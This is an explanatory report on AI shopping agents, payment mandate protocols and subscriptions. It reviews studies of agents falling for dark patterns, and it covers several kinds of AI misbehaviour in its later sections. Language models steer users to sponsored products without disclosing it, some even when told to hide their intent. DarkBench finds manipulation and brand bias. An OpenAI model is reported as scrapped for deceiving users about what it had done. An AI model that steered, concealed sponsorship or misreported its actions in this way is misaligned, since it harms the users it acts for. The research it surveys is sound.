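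The specification is inconsistent about units. Its definition of an amount range uses whole cents, so $80 is written as 8000, but the example below it gives a maximum of 100.50, which only makes sense in dollars. The budget example uses 1000.00 and doesn't mention cents. If an agent writes 8000 to mean $80 and the wallet reads the number as dollars, the user has signed a limit of $8,000. If the agent writes 80 and the wallet reads it as cents, the wallet refuses every order. A later version can easily correct this, but until then two companies can follow the specification in good faith and disagree about what the user signed.

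The maximum number of payments has a similar flaw. A payment passes if the maximum is greater than or equal to the "current occurrences". If a wallet counts only completed payments, a maximum of 12 allows a thirteenth payment.

Counting across companies is harder to fix. AP2 explains that a budget requires tracking what the agent has already spent but does not assign the job to one company. The pet shop cannot easily do it, because the budget is in the payment mandate and the shop receives the checkout mandate. The user's wallet is the natural choice, but a payment mandate can allow several cards, which the user may keep in different wallets. If the agent places one $80 order through each of two wallets, each wallet handles only one payment, which is within the budget, but the user pays $160 in total.

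Under AP2, agents are not supposed to approve overlapping purchases under the same mandate. Wallets and card networks may reject such purchases but don't have to. The user therefore depends largely on the agent following the rule, although AP2 treats the agent as a possible attacker. Providers can reduce this risk by putting ordinary code between the language model and its signing key, as the documentation suggests, so that the model cannot sign a purchase until the code has checked it.

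AP2 requires the checker to add every approved payment to the total but has no rule for subtracting refunds. If a user returns a torn $40 bag, the agent may be unable to order a replacement until next month.

EMVCo's proposed shared service, Intent Services, would track the agent's spending, so both wallets could check that it had already spent $80. The draft also covers events after a purchase, which could include refunds. EMVCo presents the service as a complement to signed mandates, since a signature cannot show how much of a budget is left.

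A shared record would also have drawbacks. AP2 is meant to show each company only the limits it needs, whereas a shared service could collect detailed information about what people plan to buy. Wallets would also need a rule for outages, because without the service they would have to either refuse legitimate orders or approve orders without knowing the total. The public could comment on the draft until 30 September 2026, and PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) still described the service as a proposal two days later.

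### Mastercard's 30-day limit and other approaches

Mastercard released a mandate system called Verifiable Intent in March 2026. Draft version 0.1 links three layers of signed records (Mastercard, *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, 2026).

In the first layer, the card provider gives the user a credential that lasts about a year. In the second, the user signs with a key on their device. This signature lasts about 15 minutes if the user is approving a finished purchase, or between 24 hours and 30 days if they are setting limits for an agent that will act alone. The third layer exists only when the agent acts alone. The agent signs the final purchase in two parts, one for the card network and one for the seller, and both expire after about five minutes.

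Mastercard designed the system to work with different agent protocols and other payment networks, so it does not have to compete with AP2. The two share many features, including budgets, recurrence limits and an agent key named in the user's mandate. The 30-day maximum is the most important difference for recurring commitments.

Under that maximum, the dog food user could sign a new $80 budget at the start of each month, though a 30-day mandate would leave the last day of a 31-day month uncovered. If the user does not sign again, the orders stop, whereas under a negative option they would continue until the user cancelled. A user who gave the dog away would lose at most the rest of one month's budget.

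The limit would also help with the software plan. The agent could not obtain permission a year in advance, so it would have to ask in the 30 days before buying the next term, when the seller has often announced the new price. The user could approve that price instead of relying on a formula that might be misunderstood. However, users would receive more requests and might stop reading them.

Under Verifiable Intent, software can check the amount, seller and recipient of a payment, but the product's brand, colour and size are included only as information and are not enforced. If a user asks for food for an elderly dog and the agent buys puppy food at the same price, the description would not stop the purchase, but it may help the user in a later dispute.

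The original version of the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe published in September 2025, uses a narrower permission that covers one purchase from one seller, up to a maximum amount and before an expiry date. The dog food agent would need a new permission for every bag. This is inconvenient for a user who wants regular deliveries, but it keeps permission for one payment from being used for a year of charges.

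The Machine Payments Protocol, a system for programs that pay for online services, includes a "subscription intent" that identifies a request as one for repeated payments. AP2, by contrast, would record a subscription's first payment in the same way as a one-time purchase. The separate label can prompt the wallet to request details about later charges and the approval screen to show them, but it informs the user only if the screen does show them.

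### Can the user take a mandate back?

If the user buying dog food gives the dog away on 1 June, seven of the twelve monthly mandates remain, worth up to $560. AP2 version 0.2 has no procedure for revoking them. If the provider has built a way to remove the task from the agent, the user can do that, and an honest agent will then stop ordering.

Signed mandates remain valid until they expire, even if the user changes their mind. A wallet that receives one checks the signatures and limits but receives no notice that the user has withdrawn permission, so the user has to rely on the agent to stop, even if they no longer trust it. AP2 defines four error messages for refusing a mandate, and none of them covers withdrawn permission.

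The user can also stop the orders by blocking the card, but this stops payments they want too. The provider can destroy the agent's signing key, but that would make every open mandate that names the key unusable, including the ones for groceries and train tickets. Short expiry dates limit the loss without any action by the user, but only after the current mandate expires.

Changing a limit is more complicated than ending it. Suppose the user wants to reduce the July budget from $80 to $60. If the old mandate remains valid when the agent receives the new one, the agent can spend a combined $140.

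Dakota's mandates originally could not be changed, so a customer who wanted a new limit had to cancel the old mandate and create another. The replacement started with nothing spent, which gave the agent a fresh budget for the same period. Dakota now lets customers add a new version to an existing mandate and carries the earlier spending over. If an agent has spent 9,000 of a 10,000 limit and the customer raises the limit to 20,000, the agent has 11,000 left. The old versions remain readable, which helps because, as Subscription Insider points out, whoever settles a later dispute must be able to establish what the agent was allowed to do on the day of the purchase.

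EMVCo's proposed service could make revocation more reliable. PYMNTS reports that it could record whether a mandate is still active. The user would withdraw permission once, and every wallet that checked the record would refuse the next order. The service would work only if wallets had to check the record before each payment.

Even if revoking a mandate worked perfectly, existing subscriptions would continue, so an app with a single "stop" button would mislead many users unless it also listed those subscriptions.

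### What does a valid signature prove?

A complete set of valid mandates shows that someone used the right key to approve particular limits and that nobody has altered those limits since. It also links the limits to the agent that made the purchase and to an order that the seller signed. If an agent spent $200 under an $80 limit, the discrepancy would be visible in the records, and the wallet should already have refused the payment. An ordinary card payment provides no comparable record of what the cardholder told an agent to do.

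The signature does not prove that the limits match what the user wanted. The agent drafts the mandate, and AP2 does not specify how it should turn a conversation into limits. The trusted surface prevents the agent from secretly changing the draft, but it displays the draft as written, including any mistakes. If the agent translates "$80 a month" into $80 per order and $960 in total, the mandate still passes every check.

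AP2 is meant to catch such errors by requiring the agent to restate its understanding of the task before the user approves. This helps if the restatement makes the error visible. "Up to $80 per order and $960 in total" sounds like what the user asked for, even though it allows the same spending as "The agent could spend $960 in January," which would probably make them stop. The protocol does not require the approval screen to show this kind of worst case, or an open payment mandate to include any amount limit.

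A signature also cannot prove that the user understood the terms. According to AP2, verified mandates and receipts can serve as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". At most, they show what the approval screen displayed, since a user can approve with a fingerprint without reading the screen carefully. The signed mandate is therefore good evidence of authentication, and of authorization up to the stated limits, but weaker evidence of consent.

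## Do AI agents fall for manipulative sign-up pages?

AI agents fall for many of the manipulative designs that fool people, and in one large experiment they did so about twice as often as people did. A signed mandate does not prevent these mistakes, because an unwanted $12 membership still fits within an $80 limit. Most published figures come from 2024 and 2025 models. Tests from 2026 show that stronger models resist better, but a marketplace can still steer them without making any false statements.

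### A test shop with a free trial in the way

Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, built four websites with 14 dark patterns they could switch on and off: a shop, a news site, a music service and a health portal. In the shop, a pop-up offers a free trial of a premium membership that later charges the card on file. A prominent button accepts the trial, but to refuse it, the visitor has to open "more options" and choose "I don't want benefits". Another pattern silently adds a warranty to the cart with every product. On the news site, an article advertised as free leads to a pop-up for a trial, although visitors can read the article without starting one.

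The researchers tested six agents, four of them commercial products and two from academic projects. In the main test, all six ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers gave the agents ordinary tasks, such as buying the best-reviewed water bottle, and recorded every click. They counted an agent as falling for the warranty if it checked out without removing the warranty.

With one manipulative design pattern switched on, agents fell for it in 41% of runs on average. The rate was 72% for Skyvern and 69% for BrowserUse, but only 15% for WebArena and 12% for Agent-E. The low rates are misleading. The researchers watched 50 recordings in which weaker agents avoided the pattern but failed the task, and in most of them the agent got stuck at a pop-up or never reached the page where the pattern would have worked. A more useful measure is how often an agent finished the task and avoided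 the pattern. No agent did both in more than 22% of runs, and Skyvern did so in 16%.

Real websites often use several dark patterns at once, so the team also ran 79 scenarios with two, three or four. Agents finished fewer tasks as the number of patterns rose, and some patterns that had never worked alone began to work. BrowserUse ignored a donation banner on the news site when it was the only pattern, but when the site also had three pop-ups, BrowserUse opened several of them at once, kept clicking on things behind them and pressed "donate now".

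The rate also depended on the model. Across three of the agents, it averaged 51% with GPT-4o, 54% with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But GPT-4o had both the highest rate of any agent-model combination, in Skyvern, and the lowest, in Agent-E, so it is hard to judge how safe an agent is from its model alone.

The study did not test people, and its reviewers criticised this omission. If shoppers fall for the same pop-ups 41% of the time, a user loses little by having an agent shop instead.

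### People on the same pages

Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) tested people as well as agents in *DECEPTICON*. They wrote 600 tasks for generated websites and 100 for archived copies of real ones, each with a dark pattern that a careful visitor could avoid. Every agent finished nearly all the tasks on versions of the generated sites without dark patterns. The researchers counted a pattern as successful if it produced its intended result, whether or not the agent finished the task.

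Six agents fell for between 60% and 79% of the patterns on the generated sites. The 200 human participants, who had not been told about the patterns, fell for 31%. On the archived sites the figures were 55% to 71% for agents and 33% for people. The gap on the generated sites varied with the type of pattern:

| Type of pattern | Agents that fell for it | People who fell for it |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking: hidden fees, pre-ticked extras, items added to the basket | 50–86% | 55% |
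| Obstruction: extra barriers to what the user wants | 86–100% | 44% |
| Social proof: claims about what other customers do | 60–94% | 18% |
| Urgency: countdowns and low-stock messages | 50–88% | 23% |
| Misdirection: confusing wording or visual emphasis | 47–66% | 23% |
| Forced action: an unwanted step that seems compulsory | 46–72% | 34% |

Sneaking is the type of manipulative design most likely to produce an unwanted subscription. It worked on people more often than any other type, and the best agent resisted it about as well as they did.

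*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) found that people and agents behaved more alike. A browser extension inserted dark patterns into 55 live websites, including Amazon, Domino's and the *New York Times*. Five agents and 29 people worked on tasks from the same set of 313, and 25 of the 29 people believed the patterns were part of the websites. Both groups avoided preselected options, trick wording and hidden information less than half the time, but avoided guilt-inducing buttons and fake claims of popularity more than 85% of the time.

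The two studies' results on claims of popularity differ sharply, and the tasks probably explain much of the difference. In one example from Guo and colleagues, the claim promotes a free trial beside a visible "No, thanks" button, so an agent with a different task can decline. Cuvin and colleagues include tasks such as buying the best air fryer, where an agent can mistake a seller's claim for evidence of which one is best. The human samples also differ. The 29 participants were young and well educated, and other shoppers might have done worse.

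OpenAI's agent often paused to ask for confirmation during the live-site tests. The researchers had a second model reply, and it approved every request. That agent's results therefore apply to a user who approves everything, and a more careful user might have stopped some of the mistakes.

But supervision has weaknesses too. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), an exploratory study on synthetic websites, compared agents, people, and agents supervised by people. Supervising an agent could narrow people's attention and add to their mental workload, so they could miss things too.

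### Add-ons, trials and cancelling

The clearest results concern add-ons. Guo and colleagues inserted preselected options, including a membership at $99.99 a year. An agent that doesn't deselect such an option commits to a recurring payment while buying something else.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (Shi, Fang and Chen, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from autumn 2025. The simulated shop added an unrequested item, such as a donation, to the cart. The agents had a general warning that websites might not be trustworthy, but with all five models, every agent that reached the altered cart checked out with the item still in it. All of them also accepted a total that the shop had inflated by 20%, which no longer matched the item prices. The study has no human comparison, but a shopper who failed to notice an extra item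 every time would be unusual.

Free trials produced more varied results. The trial pop-up in the study by Ersoy and colleagues worked at least some of the time on Skyvern, BrowserUse and DoBrowser, the three most capable agents. The other three never accepted the trial, but they also failed the task every time. The researchers published rates only for broad categories, not for the pop-up itself. On the live sites, agents usually resisted a bright button offering "$0 for first month, then $16.99/mo" beside a plainer "No thanks". Agents seem to handle a trial offer fairly well if the price is visible and refusing takes one click, but worse if the seller has preselected the option or placed the refusal behind another menu.

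Nobody has measured separately how often agents miss a monthly price hidden on a sign-up page. Guo and colleagues group hidden subscriptions with other hidden costs. In their example, the page has a line that says "See extra fee of the product", and a visitor who never clicks it fails the test. Agents failed such tests more than half the time, which suggests that many would also miss a monthly price behind a link.

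There is even less evidence on cancelling. Obstruction was the most effective type of pattern in the table above. Cuvin and colleagues count hard-to-cancel subscriptions as obstruction, but they also count pages that make prices hard to compare, and they report no separate result for cancelling. They also stopped each agent after 15 steps, while the FTC alleges that cancelling Uber One could take 32 actions. The experiments show that agents often give in when refusing takes extra work, but not how an agent would handle a long cancellation process if cancelling were its whole task.

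### Why do agents fall for them?

Researchers most often blame the way agents pursue their task. When a pop-up interrupts a purchase, the quickest way past it is usually the button the seller prefers. Ersoy and colleagues found that the two agents best at getting past obstacles were also the two most likely to accept the offers in them. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* likewise concludes that agents tend to put finishing the task before protecting the user, whereas people are more likely to fall for a dark pattern out of habit or through mental shortcuts. An agent told to buy a water bottle can buy it and report success without checking whether it also bought a membership.

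A second explanation is how agents read pages. Some work from screenshots, some from the page's code, and some from the accessibility tree, a simplified outline that browsers produce for screen readers. An agent that reads only code can miss what is obvious on a screen. Working without screenshots, BrowserUse clicked on things behind pop-ups that a person would normally have closed first.

Agents can read pale text that people overlook, but better access to the page has not reliably helped them avoid manipulation. When Ersoy and colleagues gave screenshots to three agents, all three finished fewer tasks, and two fell for more manipulative patterns. Cuvin and colleagues found that one model fell for 45% of patterns with only the page outline and 65% with labelled screenshots. Shi and colleagues tested links that led to the wrong website, with the false address visible only in the outline.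 The agents had the outline but still followed the links in at least 84% of cases.

Agents also tend to treat a seller's text as fact. In one example from Cuvin and colleagues, two air fryers were both priced at $882.90, but the page claimed that one had previously cost $1,669.99. The agent chose that one because it took the old price as a sign of better value or quality. Agents can also fall for a trick they have recognised. In another example, an agent correctly identified a double negative about sharing personal data as deceptive and worked out what it meant, but then chose the wrong answer.

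Agents can also fall for prompt injection, but Ersoy and colleagues note that there are few documented cases outside laboratories. Dark patterns are already common, and they work on agents even though they were designed for people.

### Poor choices on truthful pages

Agents can choose badly even when everything on the page is true. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine simulated marketplaces in which each task has exactly one best product. Each marketplace has two versions with the same products and final prices. One version treats all products alike, while the other promotes certain products through rankings, sponsored slots, badges, preselected add-ons and similar techniques.

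Agents running on models from five families bought the best product in 78.6% of runs without steering and 17.3% of runs with it. They bought a promoted product in 63% of steered runs and almost never otherwise. Agents running on Grok 4.3 bought a promoted product in 92% of steered runs.

The researchers then tested each technique separately on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, at its low reasoning setting. Without steering, the model always bought the best product in these tasks. Sponsored slots reduced its success rate to 63%, rankings that favoured other products to 75%, and prices that appeared late to 83%. Preselected add-ons and upgrades, the technique most closely associated with unwanted subscriptions, had a smaller effect, reducing it to 90%.

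A sponsored slot affects whether agents buy a product, as well as whether they notice it. In one test, agents opened an inferior product's page in 45 of 60 runs but never bought it. After the researchers moved the product to a sponsored slot near the top, agents bought it in 48 of 60 runs.

Agents also stop looking too soon. In a catalogue of 2,112 products, GPT-5.6 Sol found the best one in 90% of runs without steering, using its high reasoning setting. With steering, it failed in all 50 runs, stopping each time on the first of 88 pages of results.

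Even the order of words in a request affects the agent's choice. When a user asked for a laptop with low weight and long battery life, without ranking the two, the agent usually favoured whichever came first. Across five types of product, it bought the inspected item that was best on the first-named quality in 45 of 50 runs, and in 41 of 50 when the order was reversed. So asking for a music service that is "cheap and easy to cancel" might get a user a different subscription from asking for one that is "easy to cancel and cheap".

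Prices disclosed late are especially relevant to free trials, which start at $0. In one test, the search results showed the price of a product's basic version, but the price of the version the user needed appeared only on the product page. GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model than Sol, bought the wrong product in 35 of 60 runs, and each time it chose the one whose relevant price was disclosed late.

These errors are hard for a user to catch because the approval screen can accurately show a $15 subscription but omit the better $9 one on the second page of results.

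### Are newer models harder to fool?

The 2025 evidence, by contrast, suggested that larger models and more reasoning can make agents more susceptible. Cuvin and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, and the share of dark patterns that succeeded rose from about 40% for the smallest to 74% for the largest. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason more raised the share from about 38% to 71%. With little reasoning, it dismissed a pop-up for an air fryer as "classic marketing". With much more, it closed the pop-up but later recalled it as a possible sign that the product was good. More reasoning made little difference to OpenAI's o3, which fell for about two-thirds of the patterns at every setting.

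Li and colleagues found the opposite in 2026. With all eight of their steering techniques in use, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 52% of runs at low reasoning effort and 90% at high effort. GPT-4o and GPT-5 almost never bought it.

The two results are easier to reconcile if resistance first falls and then rises as models improve. A very weak agent cannot reach the checkout, so it cannot buy the warranty. In additional tests by Cuvin and colleagues, one small model that failed 70% of the time fell for 23% of patterns, while a more capable one that failed 10% of the time fell for 65%. Once a model can finish most tasks, further improvement may make it better at checking prices and comparing alternatives. The studies also score a model that gets stuck differently, as having avoided the pattern in the earlier study but as having failed to buy the best product in the later one. Nobody has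 run both generations of models through both tests, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

Progress has also been uneven across manipulative patterns. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 never clicked on a promotional pop-up, while GPT-4o did so in 53% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 62%. But all three models paid for the item the shop had added to the cart.

The percentages from 2025 should therefore not be used as estimates for the agents of late 2026. The kinds of mistake agents made are a better guide, since newer models still stopped searching early and misjudged prices that appeared late. None of these experiments includes Dots, Muse or any model released after July 2026, and nobody has published a repeat of the trial pop-up or the hidden warranty on the newest models. The steering test with all eight techniques is a deliberate stress test, not presented as an estimate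 of how often agents fail on real websites.

An agent's reasoning effort may affect whether it falls for manipulative pages as much as the choice of model does. Reasoning takes time and computing power, so a provider has a financial motive to keep it low for a routine $12 purchase. Reducing it could remove much of the user's protection, based on the evidence from GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Which defences help?

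Warnings help a little. Ersoy and colleagues added sentences to the user's request that ranged from general advice to exact directions for refusing the membership or removing the warranty. The exact directions worked best, reducing how often agents fell for the patterns by about 32%, to 43% of runs. To write such directions, though, a user would already have to know what the seller was going to try.

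Cuvin and colleagues gave agents definitions and examples of dark patterns, which lowered the average rate at which agents fell for them from 75% to 63%. Telling the agent which type of pattern was on the site lowered the rate to 46%. In practice, a second model would have to identify the pattern, and the experiment assumed that this model never made a mistake. When the researchers tested real models as detectors, the models identified a pattern in only 63% to 73% of the tasks.

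Specific rules about the cart worked better. Shi and colleagues told agents to check before paying that the cart contained only what the user had requested and that the total added up. Purchases of the added item fell from 100% to between 11% and 27%, depending on the model. The rules were much less effective against the inflated total. GPT-5.1 missed every 20% increase, though it noticed increases of 50% and 100% more often.

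Rules can also make an agent too cautious. With the added item in the cart, GPT-5.1 completed 53% of tasks under the general warning but only 9% under the rules, although it sometimes removed the item and continued. This may be an acceptable tradeoff for subscriptions, because a user can retry an abandoned order but will keep paying for a membership they haven't noticed.

The largest improvements came from changing how the agent makes its decision. Li and colleagues had the agent write down the user's requirements before opening the marketplace, and gave it a tool to check, before paying, whether it had searched widely enough and whether any important fact was missing. GPT-5.6 Terra's success rate under steering rose from 12% to 67%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate in the large catalogue rose from 0% to 80%. When the same advice was given as plain text, the rates reached only 30% and 13%.

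In the large catalogue, most of the gain came from the checking tool, which reached 67% by itself, compared with 7% for the written requirements alone. The full procedure took 2.6 times as long as the ordinary agent. It did little for a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, which reached 4% with it and 23% after additional training. Small models can run on a user's own device and keep purchases private, but for now they offer weaker protection against steering.

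None of these defences has been tested on a full subscription, from the trial offer to the first renewal. Comparing the cart with the request could stop many added memberships, and ordinary software can do it without a language model's judgment. AP2 has the shop make a similar comparison, but the shop may be the company that added the membership. To protect its users, an agent provider would need to run the check itself before the agent signs.

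## How could an agent work against the user it buys for?

A provider that earns money when its users subscribe has less reason to build a check that stops unwanted subscriptions, so its agent could fail the user even on an honest website. The provider could earn commissions or advertising revenue from sign-ups, and it may have subscriptions of its own to sell. The agent could also talk the user into a purchase, or use its access to the user's accounts in ways that make charges easy to add and hard to notice. Experiments show that language models often favour a sponsor and that people rarely notice, but none shows that a consumer agent now on the market does this with subscriptions.

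### How do agent providers earn money from purchases?

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts on 21 October 2026 that businesses would pay a fee when Muse, the company's personal AI agent, helps them complete a sale (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Consumers pay nothing unless they want heavier use or more advanced models. Shopping is the most common use of Muse, with an average purchase of over $200, and Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn more per American user than the several hundred dollars a year that Meta's existing apps bring in. At launch, Meta promised to keep users' conversations with Muse away from advertising (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*). A sales fee can give Meta an interest in what people buy, much as advertising would, without breaking that promise.

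ChatGPT had nearly 100 million paying customers by the end of September, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). OpenAI has also tried charging sellers. From late January 2026, Shopify merchants owed it 4% of each sale made through ChatGPT's Instant Checkout, according to Lagonsin's *OpenAI to charge 4% fee on Shopify ChatGPT checkout* (2026). OpenAI soon moved away from that feature. It takes no cut of ChatGPT Wallet purchases "to start", according to Owen's *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue* (2026), so it could add a fee later.

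AI companies also earn money from advertising. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026 and reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks. Google has shown ads in its AI-written search summaries on desktop computers since May 2025.

A sales fee on a subscription, unlike one on a single purchase, could give the agent's provider a reason to discourage cancellation. Suppose the provider earned 4% of every payment for the $15 language app. It would earn nothing from the free trial, then 60 cents a month, or $7.20 a year, until the user cancelled. Reminding the user on day six to cancel would therefore cost the provider money. If the fee applied only to the first payment, the provider would still gain from sign-ups but lose nothing when users left. Meta's plan, as Zuckerberg described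 it, concerns completed sales, so a commission on renewals is a concern rather than a documented practice.

### What do models do when they have a sponsor?

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The instructions suggested but did not require that the model favour airlines that paid the site a commission. When a user asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much.

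Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight over half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%. On average, models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

In another test, the user had already decided on an airline that was not a sponsor. GPT-5.1 still brought up a sponsored alternative 88% of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. The researchers found no false statements about the flights. But when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. An agent asked for one music service could likewise suggest another without saying that the suggestion is sponsored.

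Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten open models and two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 47% of trials, and the OpenAI models did so in 53%. These rates are approximate because a model graded the answers. For the same replies from the open models, one grader counted 47% as favouring the sponsor and another counted 71%.

The size of the commission made little difference. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising it from 1% to 20% changed the recommendation rate by at most seven percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate by about 80 points. A mild instruction was enough to influence the model's recommendations. The commission matters because it gives the provider a reason to write that instruction.

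Some sponsors can do serious harm. Payday lenders, for example, make short-term, expensive loans. When they were the sponsors and the user was in financial distress, the two OpenAI models promoted them in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 96%. In the trials by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 promoted them 71% of the time.

Users can protect themselves with the right instructions. Maier and colleagues added a sentence asking the model to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell to 1% for the open models and to zero for the OpenAI models. Telling the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight worked almost as well without the table, so the price rule probably accounted for much of the drop. A user could put the same rule in a standing instruction. But the model in the experiment was given both flights, and the rule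 would not help if the provider's search left out a cheaper subscription.

Researchers wrote the sponsorship instructions in all these tests, and none of the tests involved Muse or Dots. Ordinary quality checks might not reveal such instructions in a real product. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an early study of chatbot advertising, found that telling models to serve ads lowered their performance by only about 2% on certain benchmarks.

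### Would an agent recommend cancelling itself?

Agent providers also sell subscriptions. Suppose a user tells a Dot to cancel every subscription they no longer use, and one of them is the $20 ChatGPT plan that pays for the Dot. A neutral assistant would mention the plan, but OpenAI would lose a customer if the user cancelled it. Muse is free, but Meta earns more if the agent persuades someone to pay for a more advanced model.

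The closest evidence comes from *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which tested 14 models from five companies with 660 prompts meant to provoke six kinds of manipulative behaviour. Three language models judged the answers and found manipulation in 48% of conversations on average, with rates from 30% to 61% depending on the model.

One of the six behaviours was brand bias, such as ranking the developer's own chatbot above its rivals. It appeared in 29% of the relevant conversations on average, but in 64% of GPT-4's and 63% of GPT-4o's. The judging may have been biased, since the Gemini judge rated Gemini models more leniently in this category than the other judges did.

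The benchmark also reports "user retention", in which the chatbot tries to build a sense of friendship with the user, in 77% of the relevant conversations. That could make someone reluctant to cancel a paid plan, although the benchmark did not test this. The rate for "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it, was 79%. An agent that did this with a seller's terms could mislead its user about a renewal.

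DarkBench tested models from 2024 or earlier with deliberately provocative prompts, and could not test the private instructions that companies add to their products. Its results show that a model can favour its maker, but not that today's agents hide their own fees. Users can guard against this conflict more easily than others because they know which company runs their agent and can check its fees themselves.

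### Can an agent talk people into a purchase?

An AI agent may influence a buyer in conversation by describing one product more warmly than others. This is harder for a regulator to document than a manipulative button or box on a web page, which can be photographed. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested this kind of influence on 2,012 American e-book readers. Each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles, expecting to receive it. The researchers randomly labelled a fifth of the displayed books "sponsored" and promoted them in one of five ways. The groups that shopped by chat used five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

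| Method of promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Score for identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat that tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chat with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chat told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

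Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias, and the reported score is the average across participants. Only 22% of people in the ordinary persuasive chat reported any bias, and 15% did when the model hid its intent. Those who noticed the ordinary persuasion usually identified the sponsored books.

When models described books neutrally in chat, choices were almost the same as with the search page. Choices changed when the models were told to persuade. They then wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about others, and often added warnings or doubts about the alternatives. Conversations with more of those doubts were more likely to end with a sponsored choice, although this is only a correlation. An agent selling a language app could likewise call a cheaper one "a bit basic".

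The evidence that the persuasion harmed anyone is weaker. Participants could exchange their book for $1, and most people in every group did. Those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were about as likely to keep the book as everyone else. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share of this group who kept the book fell by about five percentage points. The persuasion therefore changed which book people chose without measurably changing how many thought it was worth more than a dollar. But the participants were not spending their own money, and a book is a one-time purchase, whereas a subscription that seems appealing at first may look worse after six payments.

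An agent could also steer someone by choosing which questions to ask. It might ask the language learner about offline lessons, which only the sponsor offers, and never ask about price. Each question would be reasonable, and the learner would seem to have chosen freely. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) explores this in simulated shopping tasks with no human participants. The risk is plausible, but so far there is no evidence of it from real buyers.

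### What can go wrong with standing access?

An agent with a saved card, website logins and access to email can start a subscription and then file away the messages that would reveal it. For now, Dots and Muse require approval before every purchase, which blocks the most direct way of adding an unwanted charge.

An agent could deceive its user about what it has done. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users in this way, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). OpenAI says the model it chose for Dots, its work agent, is much better aligned. If an agent falsely reported that it had cancelled a gym membership, the user would have no reason to check, and the gym would keep charging them.

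The greater fear is that a provider would profit from its users' inattention, even if nobody planned it. Companies routinely show two versions of a product to different customers and keep the one that performs better. Suppose one version of an agent lists upcoming renewals in its weekly summary and another leaves them out. If the provider earns from renewals and judges the versions by revenue, it will keep the one that omits them. *TourMart* (2026), a study of commissions in AI travel agents, points out that such tests measure whether the customer booked. They don't show whether a recommendation was a better match or only earned a higher commission.

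### Should providers owe their users loyalty?

Human agents already owe their principals loyalty. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an agent may not take a material benefit from a third party for acting on the principal's behalf unless the principal consents. A travel agent who secretly accepted money from a hotel for booking a client there would breach this duty. Providers of AI agents can deny that they are their users' agents, so lawmakers would have to impose the duty on them directly. It could cover all the conflicts above, as well as ones nobody has thought of yet.

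The most serious objection to the duty is that it may conflict with the business it governs. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen argue that the directors of a company such as Facebook cannot put users first while also owing loyalty to shareholders who profit from those users' data. If sellers fund Muse, Meta would face a similar conflict with every recommendation. A court might avoid the conflict by reading the duty so narrowly that it changes little, or by accepting a consent clause in the terms of service.

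Disloyalty is also hard to prove, because recommending one $15 app is not obviously disloyal. The sponsorship experiments suggest that an auditor could randomly change which seller pays and see whether the agent's recommendations change with it. Auditors would need access to the provider's systems. Salvi and colleagues propose independent audits of both the instructions and the model's behaviour. Reading the instructions alone would not be enough. When Wu and colleagues told GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini to consider only the customer's interests, both often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

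### Is disclosure enough?

A milder rule would require the agent to tell users who pays its provider. US law already provides some basis for this, since the FTC can treat a ranking as deceptive if it looks objective but secretly depends on payment. Disclosure costs providers little, lets them keep offering free agents, and lets users decide how much a conflict of interest matters to them.

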